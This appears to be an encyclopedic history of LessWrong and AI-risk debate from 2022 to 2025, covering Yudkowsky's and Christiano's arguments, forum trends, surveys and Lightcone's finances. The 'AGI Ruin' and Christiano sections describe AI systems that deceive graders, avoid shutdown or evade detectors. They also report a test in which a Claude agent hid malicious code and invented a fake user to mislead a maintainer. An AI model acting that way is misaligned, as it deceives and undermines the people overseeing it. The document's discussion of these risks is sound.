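# The Rationalist Community and AI Risk, 2022–2025

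## The community before 2022 and Yudkowsky's two posts

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who work together on reasoning better, mostly on the forum LessWrong, on related blogs and at local meetups. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, and the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 and filled it with the Sequences, his long series of daily essays on evidence, belief and bias. Activity declined in 2015 and 2016 (Bloom, *A brief history of LessWrong*, 2019), and a team under Oliver Habryka relaunched the site in 2017.

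Concern about AI predates the LessWrong forum. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He came to think this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI wrote in January 2024 that its main work from about 2006 to 2012 was building communities such as the rationalist one. According to LessWrong's entry *topic that must not be named*, Yudkowsky at first barred the site's users from discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. The ban lasted until the end of April 2009.

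The community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to that movement, gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, compared with MIRI's spending of a little over $7.4 million.

In the same December 2020 update, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote that a research programme begun three years earlier had "largely failed". The programme, most of it private, had sought a new technical basis for AI that people could align, without using gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's internal numbers by which modern systems learn. By failure, Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main effort. He could not tell whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject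 or the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that the work was going too slowly for the time he thought remained before AGI. Some colleagues still hoped to rescue the theory, and others left. MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most of the other alignment proposals they had seen, and the organisation spent the next two years looking for another plan.

### "Death With Dignity"

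On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment and that humanity was not going to solve it, or even try very hard. He gave the theoretical schemes of Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, no chance of working in time. He thought Chris Olah's research on how neural networks work internally might at best let someone at the AI company DeepMind raise a speculative alarm, and that managers with competitors close behind them would then find reasons to carry on.

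If survival is that unlikely, a person who works for survival alone has little motivation to continue. Yudkowsky proposed that people instead try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measured in humanity's log odds of survival. If the chance of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity.

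Doubling the odds of survival adds one bit, and so counts as the same gain in dignity, whatever the starting probability. A 1% chance has odds of 1 to 99, and doubling them to 2 to 99 raises the chance to about 2%. A 50% chance has odds of 1 to 1, and doubling them to 2 to 1 raises the chance to about 67%. Work that makes survival one percentage point more likely can therefore count for as much dignity as work that makes it nearly seventeen points more likely. Bits also add up, and seven doublings would raise a 1% chance to about 56%. Yudkowsky granted that enough dignity would amount to survival, but told readers not to get their hopes up.

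Much of the post concerns plans that Yudkowsky thought people should refuse. He imagined a reader with a clever scheme that will almost certainly fail, who reasons that everyone will die otherwise, so they might as well assume it works. He answered that people who think this way rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, have a one in a thousand chance of all being true. He expected that if any world survived, its people would have kept an accurate picture of their situation and been well placed to benefit from unforeseen luck. He also ruled out lying to the public to keep it calm or to raise money, because he thought good people who lie lose the ability to coordinate with anyone. He rejected extreme and unethical acts because he thought none would save the world. One commenter objected that such a strategy would be worth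 adopting if it improved the odds by even one part in 100,000. The reply was that people judge such small changes so badly that they get even the direction wrong.

The post's date and its last question caused confusion. In that question, an imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke and gets the answer "Why, of course!" A MIRI colleague then explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and that last answer were jokes. The rest was Yudkowsky's honest view and a way of thinking that he found motivating. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its staff to share either the estimate or the attitude. Its researchers did not all share the estimate. When they were surveyed a year earlier, the five who answered had put the probability of disaster at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent.

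Several readers objected to the arithmetic. They pointed out that someone who is unsure how bad things are should care about expected survival, which effort raises far more when the chance of survival is near 50% than when it is close to zero. Suppose a person is 90% confident that humanity's chance is 1%, and 10% confident that it is 50%. A project that doubles the odds only if the gloomy view is right adds about 0.9 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. One that doubles them only if the hopeful view is right adds about 1.7 points. The second project is nearly twice as good when measured by expected survival, but the first is nine times as good when measured in expected bits.

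The reply in the comments compared the problem to betting. A gambler who expects to make many more bets wagers a fraction of the money each time, rather than staking it all on a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of bankruptcy. Similarly, log odds are a guide for the short run, while the chances of survival are very low and more opportunities lie ahead. Over the long run, the aim is still the plain probability of survival. This reply concedes the mathematical point, so Yudkowsky's remaining argument is psychological. He claimed that people who allow themselves to plan for hopeful worlds will soon stop checking whether they live in one. His only evidence was his own observation, though Christiano, who disagreed with him about much else, agreed with him on this.

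Other readers disliked the slogan. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), accepted the goal of raising the log odds but found the phrase depressing, and noted that a web search for it led to articles about terminally ill people ending their lives. He preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a player who is losing badly works out which cards could still bring a win (the "outs") and plays as though one of them will come. Commenters replied that nobody knows all of humanity's outs the way a Magic player knows the deck. They worried that people who see only one way to avoid defeat may talk themselves into something drastic, and that a few such people could do harm. Ladish thought the worry legitimate but saw the shortage of good plans as a bigger problem. He also mentioned a leading alignment researcher who had lost motivation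 after hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. But one reader of Yudkowsky's original post wrote that it had finally convinced them to work on alignment. These are anecdotes, and Ladish did not know how many people would react as he did.

Posts about AI on the forum rose steeply after that April.

### "AGI Ruin"

The April post took the terrible odds for granted. Two months later, *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gave his reasons in a list of 43 points that he called poorly organised. His standard for success was low. He would have accepted a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and did not ask for proof of safety or a machine with perfect values. He also thought alignment was possible in principle, and guessed that researchers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a safe superintelligence in six months. The difficulty,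 he thought, was doing it soon, without the textbook, and on the first critical attempt.

Most of the argument depends on that last condition. Engineers usually learn by failing and trying again. Yudkowsky claimed that a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, leaving no one to try again. As an example, he described a system that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, pays an unwitting person to mix the resulting proteins, and then builds microscopic machines that strike the whole population at once. Developers could experiment on weaker systems first, but at some point they would have to run one strong enough to do this and find out whether it did.

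Yudkowsky argued that simply declining to build powerful AI would not work, because computer chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving. He expected five more groups to reach the leader's capability within two years. If one group built only weak, harmless systems, someone else would build the dangerous ones. He concluded that the first group to succeed would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something large enough to stop all the others. His deliberately exaggerated example was destroying every advanced AI chip in the world. An AI that could do that would itself be dangerous, so he thought developers could not stay safe by keeping their AI weak.

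Developers train a network by scoring its outputs and adjusting it until the scores improve. They cannot do this with outputs that might kill them, so they have to train the system in safe conditions, and any good behaviour it learns must then hold in conditions it has never met. Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect that it would not. Human graders make systematic mistakes, and a system that learns to satisfy them learns to exploit those mistakes. A strong enough system could earn higher scores by deceiving the graders or replacing them. He also argued from evolution that even a perfect scoring rule would not give the system the corresponding goal. Natural selection shaped humans only to spread their genes, yet people do not pursue that goal, and they invented contraception once they had the technology.

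He also argued that abilities should carry over to new situations even when goals do not, because mistaken beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which training corrects. A goal that fits every training example but differs from the intended one elsewhere produces no error for training to correct. A system might therefore become competent in many new settings while keeping a goal that only looked right in the old ones. It would be hard to solve this by building a machine that lets people switch it off whatever its goals are, because almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent without this tendency.

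Another hope was to look inside the system and see what it was planning. Yudkowsky replied that nobody understood the enormous arrays of numbers that make up a modern network. He argued that even if researchers could read them and caught a moderately capable system planning murder, they would have grounds to shut it down but would still not know how to build a stronger system without such plans, and a less careful company would go ahead anyway. Training a system until a detector stopped finding bad thoughts would partly remove the thoughts and partly select for ones the detector could not find. Checking the system's proposals would not help much either, because humans could nearly have made any plan they can fully follow.

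The list ends with Yudkowsky's assessment of the field. He thought that most safety researchers chose problems on which they could publish a success, and that another billion dollars would mostly produce noise. He said he could immediately point out holes in any organisation's plan. He also took it as a bad sign that he was still the person writing such a list, after twenty-one years and in poor health.

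### Christiano's reply

The most influential answer, Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), appeared on 19 June. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. His post opened with 19 substantial points of agreement. He too saw a good chance that AI systems would deliberately and permanently take power away from humanity, perhaps in something like a sudden coup, and he thought no existing plan was likely to work without a lot of revision.

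Christiano then listed 27 disagreements, starting with the critical attempt. He accepted that developers must get the first dangerous system right on the first try, but not that researchers can learn nothing useful before then, and he accused Yudkowsky of treating the first claim as if it implied the second. He argued that researchers could already build small models of alignment failures, try to interpret networks to standards nobody had yet met, and work on open theoretical questions. But nothing forced companies to wait for the answers, since a firm can sell a valuable product without having solved alignment. He thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific one only somewhat harder.

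Much of the rest of their disagreement depends on how gradually AI improves. Yudkowsky pictured a leap from safe training conditions to lethal ones, while Christiano expected developers to keep training their systems as capabilities grew, so no single step would be as large. He argued that before any AI could design lethal nanotechnology, other AIs would be able to do slightly less impressive things, because training rewards impressive results and selects against systems that hide their abilities. He expected some of those earlier systems to speed up alignment research. He thought people could check that research even when they couldn't have produced it, because verifying a result is much easier than finding one in nearly every field.

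He thought evolution was a weak comparison because nobody was steering it. Animal breeding was a closer one and supported a much more tentative conclusion. If breeders were actively selecting humans for friendliness and a willingness to be corrected, he thought those humans would quite likely end up with both traits, at least across the present range of human abilities. He also thought MIRI's failure to find a formula for an agent that accepts shutdown was little evidence of how hard that was, because MIRI was a small organisation and society had spent very little effort on the problem.

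Neither man could point to a decisive experiment in 2022, but one of the disputed points can now be partly checked. *AGI Ruin* gives deliberate deception of the developers as an example of a problem that will not naturally show up at safe levels of capability. Christiano answered that researchers could study it in advance. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports a November 2026 lecture in Toronto that described a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In the test, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code, hid the evidence, and created a fake user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable. This kind of deception has therefore appeared early enough for people to observe it and survive, which favours Christiano. The case doesn't show whether a remedy found at this level would still work on a far stronger system, which is what Yudkowsky doubted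 most.

On LessWrong, Christiano's reply scored higher than any other post that links to *AGI Ruin*, and a later reviewer there judged that most people working on alignment were closer to Christiano's views than to Yudkowsky's. Some of them had kept quiet about their disagreements. One commenter mentioned having written a private list of disagreements, and Yudkowsky asked why it had been private and whether people were waiting for Christiano to object before they dared to. Another commenter told Yudkowsky that he had a blind spot about the effect of his own standing in the community.

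Christiano was far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky at the time, putting the risk of humanity losing control to AI nearer 20% than 99.99%. In the comments under his reply, he guessed a 15% chance of a "singularity" by 2030 and 40% by 2040, by which he meant a change on the scale of an economy that doubles every year or two.

By November 2026 he expected much less time. Field reported that he told the Toronto audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions on Earth as humans do today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk for the coming year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that there was about a one in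 three chance of superintelligence arriving within that year if developers did not slow down. He still did not regard the outcome as settled. He thought no single current method had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and the hope was that AI systems would work out the solution themselves while their capabilities were rapidly increasing.

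## How AI became the main subject on LessWrong

In 2021 AI was one of several large subjects on LessWrong. The site sorts its posts under six broad labels, called core tags: Rationality, AI, World Modeling, World Optimization, Community and Practical. A member of the site's team, writing as Raemon (2022), compared how many posts each tag received every month in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*. No core tag covered more than 30% of posts in 2021. From April 2022 the number of AI posts rose sharply, while the numbers for most other tags barely changed.

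AI writing therefore added to what people already wrote on the forum rather than replacing it. But the front page has limited room, and by that autumn it was often almost entirely about AI. One reader who went through six months of posts put the share related to AI at about 25%. That is hard to reconcile with the front page, though the figure may depend on what counts as an AI post and on whether one counts every post or only those with enough votes to be widely seen.

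The numbers can also stay steady while the people writing change. Raemon most wanted essays on reasoning from people who had done something difficult and learned from it, and in this community those people were increasingly working on AI. One reader felt skittish about posting on other subjects after seeing so few people do it. Another missed the playful, exploratory writing of earlier years and thought the semi-professional tone of the AI posts discouraged it.

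### Why the rise began in April 2022

Raemon suspected that the rise came from Yudkowsky's two posts and two new AI systems: PaLM, a large language model from Google, and DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system that makes images from written descriptions. He thought that together they persuaded many people that the threat of disaster from AI was real and frightening, and that those people wrote posts as they worked out what to think. ChatGPT cannot have caused the rise, because OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, almost eight months after the rise began.

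*AGI Ruin* came out in June, so it can only have prolonged a rise that was already under way. The other three events came within a week of each other, so a monthly count cannot separate their effects. Yudkowsky posted "Death With Dignity" on 1 April, Google announced PaLM on 4 April, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April.

One commenter doubted that the new systems had much to do with the increase in AI posts, since people who worked on alignment already expected rapid progress and an image generator would hardly have surprised Christiano or Yudkowsky. This would be a good objection if established researchers had written the new posts, but other people seem to have written most of them. An alignment researcher who occasionally read the site observed that many AI posts came from newcomers to the field or people thinking of joining it. Another reader checked a sample of recent AI posts and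 found that only about 15% of the authors belonged to the Alignment Forum, a companion site with restricted membership whose posts automatically appear on LessWrong. Cross-posting by established researchers therefore explains little of the increase.

Some of the newcomers had a more practical reason to write. Raemon said that programmes that recruited and trained alignment researchers, such as SERI MATS and Refine, were starting to produce people who worked on the problem full time. An undergraduate commented that he had posted about AI safety six times in six months, after a single post in the previous four years. He had started working in the field because of funding and internships that he didn't think had existed before, and recent developments in AI had not changed his views much. Another commenter had heard people at effective altruism conferences in February and March 2022 recommend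 LessWrong as the place to discuss AI, and a third said that posting there was a way to get noticed and find a job.

Training programmes and conferences would normally produce gradual growth, but the count jumped in a single month. Most likely, the April post and the new models started the rise, and the growing number of careers in alignment helped sustain it. This is an inference from timing, because nobody asked a representative sample of the new authors why they started writing.

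John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gave more of the credit to "Death With Dignity". He wrote that he would not be surprised if most of the people who entered alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of that post. Newcomers told him that they had not realised how dire the situation looked, or had assumed that MIRI was dealing with it. Wentworth was relying on occasional conversations and did not keep a count, and people who talk to a LessWrong author about their reasons are more likely than other newcomers to have come through a LessWrong post. The period also includes the first four months of ChatGPT, when many people had another reason to become interested in AI.

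### Readers who stayed away and readers who came for AI

A non-technical reader in a rural area commented on Raemon's post that discussion of AI caused them severe anxiety. They had used the site regularly since its relaunch and liked most of its other writing. They had hidden everything tagged AI, but still saw so much of it in untagged posts and passing references that they were close to blocking the whole site. They wrote that browsing had felt risky since "Death With Dignity". A second reader agreed that the posts were often extremely upsetting.

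The argument that everyone may soon die left some readers with no obvious way to help. When a commenter suggested that the anxious reader could probably contribute to the field, the reader replied that this would mean risking their family's livelihood in order to be anxious all the time. Another commenter mentioned the large sums that funders were offering for safety work. A software engineer with three children answered that his experience would count for little in AI research, so he would be giving up a well-paid career to start again. He doubted that any funder would match his salary and let him stay where he lived.

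Other people were bored or overwhelmed. One reader looked at almost none of the AI posts and so visited less often. The posts rarely cited earlier work, so he could not tell whether an author had a new idea or was unknowingly repeating an old one. A subscriber who followed the site by news feed concluded that LessWrong was a place for discussing alignment, with some rationality added as an afterthought, and therefore not for him.

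Other readers wanted more posts about AI. One had used LessWrong since the beginning and came almost entirely for the AI discussion, because the site had thoughtful people who disagreed with him and better software than Reddit. Several others found posts on other subjects distracting, and one asked for a setting that would show only AI posts. A newcomer with a background in psychology and machine learning had discovered the forum through a Twitter thread criticising it, and was glad to find people thinking hard about AI.

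These comments show that the AI posts attracted some people and drove others away. They are a poor guide to the numbers, because people who had already left were unlikely to see the question.

### The site team's response

Raemon regarded alignment as the most urgent and important problem in the world and did not want to turn anyone away from it. But he and a colleague had two worries. The first was that the site would become less varied. LessWrong had always brought together people with different interests, and someone with something other than AI to offer might see a page full of AI posts and leave.

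His second worry was that the site would attract people interested in AI without teaching them to reason well, and so lose the quality that made its AI discussion worth having. He thought the community's main advantage in alignment was its culture of careful reasoning. Nobody yet knew how to solve alignment, and the problem raised hard philosophical questions as well as political ones that tend to make people think badly.

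Raemon acknowledged that one prominent AI researcher disagreed with him about this. A commenter also disagreed, and thought it was probably harmful to insist that everyone in alignment read Yudkowsky's Sequences. He had read little of them himself, and some talented friends he had steered towards the field disliked that style of writing. Another commenter argued that the Sequences made assumptions about the brain that the success of neural networks had since overturned. Raemon also considered them partly out of date, because they responded to mistakes people were making twenty years earlier, and he hoped someone would write something newer to serve as a foundation.

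The team's measures mostly raised the visibility of other writing and left the AI posts where they were:

- The full collection of Yudkowsky's essays runs to about 400 posts, so the team made a shorter selection, the Sequences Highlights, that a newcomer could read in a weekend.
- They paid for a polished version of the handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that runs reasoning workshops, and published it in instalments over a month.
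- They limited the front page's random recommendations from the archive to posts on rationality and world modelling.
- They rewrote the page that introduces the site, partly to explain why there was so much about AI.

Readers could already rank posts with any tag higher or lower on their own front page, or hide them, but several commenters had not known this. In January 2023 the team made these controls more prominent and began ranking posts on rationality and world modeling higher by default, as it explained in *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)*. The filters depended on accurate tags, but a new post could wait hours for a moderator to tag it. One reader had been tagging AI posts by hand and reloading the page to hide them.

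Some readers asked why the team did not move all the AI discussion to the Alignment Forum. Raemon replied that the Alignment Forum was meant for a few especially good posts that researchers could show to outsiders, and that moving the discussion would not change what people on LessWrong were thinking about. He also considered AI part of LessWrong's original subject, since one way to study rationality is to ask how to build a perfectly rational mind from scratch.

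He was also wary of simply asking for more essays on rationality, because he didn't want to balance the AI posts with untested advice from college students. The team concentrated on the software and older essays partly because paying good writers for individual pieces was expensive.

### ChatGPT and the peak of 2023

ChatGPT brought a second wave, this time of people from outside. In the spring of 2023, the team wrote in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that many recent arrivals seemed to have come because of an interest in AI, with no particular commitment to the site's standards of discussion. The trend was several years old but had become much more extreme in the previous few months. The team planned to tighten moderation and state clearer principles so that the stricter rules would seem fair. On 12 April 2023, a team member explained in *LW moderation* that the standard they had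 to enforce depended on how many new people were arriving.

Yudkowsky's article in TIME, which called for a worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems, appeared on 29 March. The influx had been building for months by then, so ChatGPT better explains the first part of it. The article may well have added to the influx afterwards.

Many measures of the site's traffic and activity peaked in 2023 and were lower in 2024. The team attributed the peak largely to ChatGPT, *AGI Ruin* and the TIME article. They also thought the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 had reduced interest in everything connected with effective altruism, including LessWrong to some extent. But the collapse came before the peak, so it doesn't easily explain the timing of the decline. Even after the decline, almost every measure of activity was four to five times its 2017 level and about twice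 the original site's peak.

### What the surveys show

Volunteers have surveyed LessWrong's users in most years since 2009. The *2022 Survey Results* list 3,083 responses for 2016, 61 for 2020 and 186 for 2022. The 2023 survey, which opened that December, received 558. Participation was voluntary, and about three quarters of respondents found the survey through LessWrong. About 38% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences. The results therefore lean towards committed users and will have missed most of the people who had stopped visiting because of AI.

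One question asked whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong had become "extremely heavy in AI alignment content" over the previous three years, on a scale from 1 (no) to 10 (yes). The 452 people who answered gave an average of 6.7. Three fifths chose 7 or higher, and a fifth chose 4 or lower. Because the question was about the world, people who approved of the change could still dislike it as readers. When people named the best and worst things about LessWrong, AI content was a common answer for both.

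Respondents also estimated the chance that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people. The median answer was 65%, and the middle half of answers ran from 30% to 80%. That median implies a 35% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. This differs from p(doom), a term that began in LessWrong comments for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster.

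The 2023 survey question asked for the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, but it appeared under the heading "Global Catastrophic Risk", so some people may have given the chance of a catastrophe instead. The organiser corrected this in the 2024 survey by asking for the chance of a catastrophe. The median answer was 30%, close to the 35% implied by the 2023 answers, so the confusion probably did not distort the 2023 median very much.

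The 2024 survey had only 279 responses and did not repeat the question about AI content. The organiser used a language model to summarise respondents' written complaints, which included too much AI content. About 24% of respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, 29% said "sorta", and 47% said no. Although AI had become the forum's main subject, only about 15% of respondents in both years' surveys worked or studied in AI.

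| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 558 | 279 |
| Work or study in AI | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Median chance of a catastrophe killing over 90% of people by 2100 | 35% (implied) | 30% |
| Median year of the singularity | 2040 | 2040 |

Respondents had also come to expect the singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, much sooner. In five successive earlier surveys, a quarter of them had put it at 2150 or later. By 2023, a quarter put it at 2060 or later. Most of that change had already appeared in the 2022 survey, but it may have come after ChatGPT's release. According to LessWrong's *Surveys*, a list of posts about such polls, the 2022 survey did not open until 30 January 2023, and the last large one before it was in 2016. The 2025 survey opened on 7 December 2025, but the list showed no results for it as of June 2026.

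A more specialised group answered a similar question in February 2026. Before the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with individual estimates from 5% to 95%. The organisers had invited leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, and one critic thought that this group represented only about 30% of thinking on the subject.

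The leaders' 25% and the LessWrong survey's figure cover different outcomes, so they don't show that the leaders were less worried than LessWrong's users. A plague that killed 95% of people and left the rest to rebuild would count as a catastrophe in the LessWrong survey, but not as the extinction or permanent disempowerment that the leaders estimated. An AI takeover that killed no one would count only in the leaders' estimate. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

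## Money, Lighthaven and the gatherings held there

Habryka's team works for Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit that runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Users told the team in interviews that they mostly lacked collaborators and detailed feedback, which new website features could do little to provide. Lightcone therefore put much of its effort into physical space from mid-2021. It ran shared offices in downtown Berkeley until early 2023 and bought a hotel in 2022.

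Money for such projects was unusually easy to get that year. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the FTX exchange, was giving large sums to effective altruist causes through the FTX Future Fund. Habryka says FTX encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, so he never planned for the campus to cover its own costs. Lightcone completed its $16.5 million purchase of the hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, on 4 November 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy a week later, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year.

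Most of the money for the hotel came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and finances work on AI risk. A company of his lent Lightcone about $20 million, enough to buy the hotel and spend $3.5 million renovating it. The renovation eventually cost about $6 million, partly because the building had much more water damage and mould than Habryka had expected. Most of the rest of the money came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme that Tallinn largely finances.

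Lightcone was still renovating the campus, renamed Lighthaven, in mid-2023 but held events there that year. The site was out of operation for a substantial part of 2024.

### The FTX grants and the lawsuit

US law lets a bankrupt company's estate, which collects money for the people the company owes, recover some of the payments the company made before bankruptcy. The estate can reclaim a gift as a "fraudulent transfer" if the company meant to cheat its creditors or was already insolvent, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. FTX's estate sued on this basis in the Delaware bankruptcy court on 13 May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The defendants included Lightcone and its legal parent, the Center for Applied Rationality.

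Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue* (2024) reported that the estate wanted back about $4.9 million that FTX had paid out during 2022. Habryka described roughly the same total as about $4 million in grants and a $1 million deposit for the hotel. He said Lightcone had spent almost all of the grants, mainly on its offices and websites, before FTX collapsed.

The two sides disagreed about whether FTX had paid for the hotel. In its complaint, the estate said FTX had wired $500,000 to a title company on 13 July 2022 and another $500,000 on 18 August as the initial deposit on the purchase. It described this money as a loan that nobody had repaid. It also alleged that much of the later grant money, including $1.5 million approved in October, had gone towards Lightcone and the purchase and renovation of the hotel. It made this last allegation "upon information and belief",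 a phrase lawyers use for something they infer but have not yet been able to check in the other side's records.

Habryka replied that no FTX funds were used in the purchase, and later wrote that FTX had never given Lightcone money directly for Lighthaven. He said the deposit had stayed with the title company and was due to go back to FTX just as FTX collapsed. By his account, the title company then failed to reach anyone at FTX, and Lightcone never had the money.

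These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Tallinn's loan was large enough to cover the whole price, which fits Habryka's statement that the deposit was not part of the final payment. But FTX did help directly with the purchase, if only temporarily, by putting up $1 million so that the sale could go ahead. It is harder to establish whether any grant money was spent on the building, because general grants can free an organisation's other money for different uses. The two sides settled, so no court decided the question.

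The estate had also complained that Lightcone ignored its letters in 2023. Habryka admitted leaving some unanswered. He had spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and all the lawyers he interviewed told him to wait, advice he later thought was probably a mistake. Lightcone then offered about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 it had, and the estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer.

The settlement cost $1.7 million, more than twice the first offer. Habryka described it as about half of what FTX had given, although it is closer to two fifths of his $4 million figure. Legal fees were about $600,000, or another 15% of that figure. Lightcone could not afford the settlement, so Tallinn and the parent organisation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid it. In return, Tallinn would give Lightcone only half of what the fund's advisers recommended until the amount withheld reached $1.29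 million.

In 2023, before the suit, Habryka told potential donors in *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding* that he thought Lightcone morally owed back around $1.5 million. He also thought bankruptcy law treated charities unfairly when they had already spent a gift on the work it was meant for. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed, arguing that FTX had made all these payments within about seven months, and that a law protecting them would encourage failing companies to give away money that belonged to their creditors. The commenter added that the charities had at least got some useful work out of the grants, while FTX's victims had got nothing.

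### Fewer funders and a smaller budget

FTX was only one of three large funders that Lightcone had relied on. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million for Lightcone over two years. Most of it was for LessWrong and exploratory projects, but $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work.

Open Philanthropy mostly recommended grants for payment by Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By late 2024, Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. Habryka said that Good Ventures had ruled out projects that did almost any rationalist community building, and that Open Philanthropy was avoiding grants that might damage Moskovitz's reputation. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, confirmed that Good Ventures had withdrawn from the area but did not give its reasons.

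Habryka said the funders had not lost faith in Lightcone's work, and a 2020 survey by Open Philanthropy gives this some support. It asked about 200 people, whom Open Philanthropy thought were doing promising work on AI safety and similar problems, what had helped them. Open Philanthropy estimated that LessWrong had produced each unit of impact at about half the cost of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The survey probably missed people whom LessWrong had harmed or put off. Rose still thought the site had been strongly positive for AI safety, but he was not sure that Open Philanthropy would have continued its support if it had been free to choose.

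Habryka estimated very roughly that Lightcone had kept a sixth of its 2022 funding. Two of its three main funders had gone, and Tallinn's arrangement halved what the third would give. Annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million. In 2023, the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave $1 million, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000. When a reader suggested in late 2024 that the staff halve their salaries, Habryka, who had given up his own pay, answered that they had already done so, on average, for the previous six to eight months.

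### Lighthaven's accounts

In 2024 Lighthaven cost $1.6 million to run, plus $1 million in interest on Tallinn's loan. It earned $1.8 million, so it lost $0.8 million. Habryka had forecast the same loss a year earlier. Running costs were twice what he expected, but revenue was $0.8 million higher than he expected, which made up the difference.

He then forecast that Lighthaven would break even in 2025. Revenue was again higher than expected, at $3.2 million, but running costs rose by $1 million when he had expected them to stay level, so Lighthaven lost about $0.4 million.

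| Lighthaven, $ million | 2024 forecast | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Interest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Revenue | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Loss | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

The table counts the 2024 interest in 2024, although Lightcone postponed that payment to 2025. In cash terms, donors therefore put about $1.4 million into Lighthaven in 2025. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) gave a figure of around $500,000, close to the loss without the late payment, for a year in which the campus held more than 35 programmes and large events.

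For many events at Lighthaven, Lightcone asked an organisation it already knew for the most it would pay, estimated how much the event would add to its own costs, and set the price halfway between the two. If an event cost Lightcone $40,000 and was worth $80,000 to its organisers, they paid $60,000. On average, organisers valued their events at about twice the cost to Lightcone, as in this example. Habryka inferred that the venue was worth about a third more to its customers than they paid. His estimate depends on customers having stated their maximum honestly, even though a higher figure meant a higher price.

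In December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure said it would probably shut down and start selling Lighthaven if it could not raise $1.4 million for the following year. It later reported $1.46 million in donations towards a goal of $2 million.

### LessOnline and Manifest

Habryka designed the campus around small conversations. Hallways at ordinary conferences tend to collect standing crowds of twenty or more, so Lighthaven has many indoor and outdoor nooks that hold at most about eight people. He hoped that some weekend visitors would return for longer programmes, and that a few would stay for years as researchers. In late 2024 he thought it would take another two or three years to tell whether this was improving the writing on LessWrong.

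Lightcone has organised LessOnline, an annual gathering for bloggers and their readers, since 2024. The first barely covered its costs. The second, in 2025, drew more than 600 people and made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000. Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander are regulars, but the event also attracts writers from outside the community, such as the economist Scott Sumner and the physicist Michael Nielsen. Judging by the guest list, the event seems broader than LessWrong's front page, though the list does not show how many sessions were about AI.

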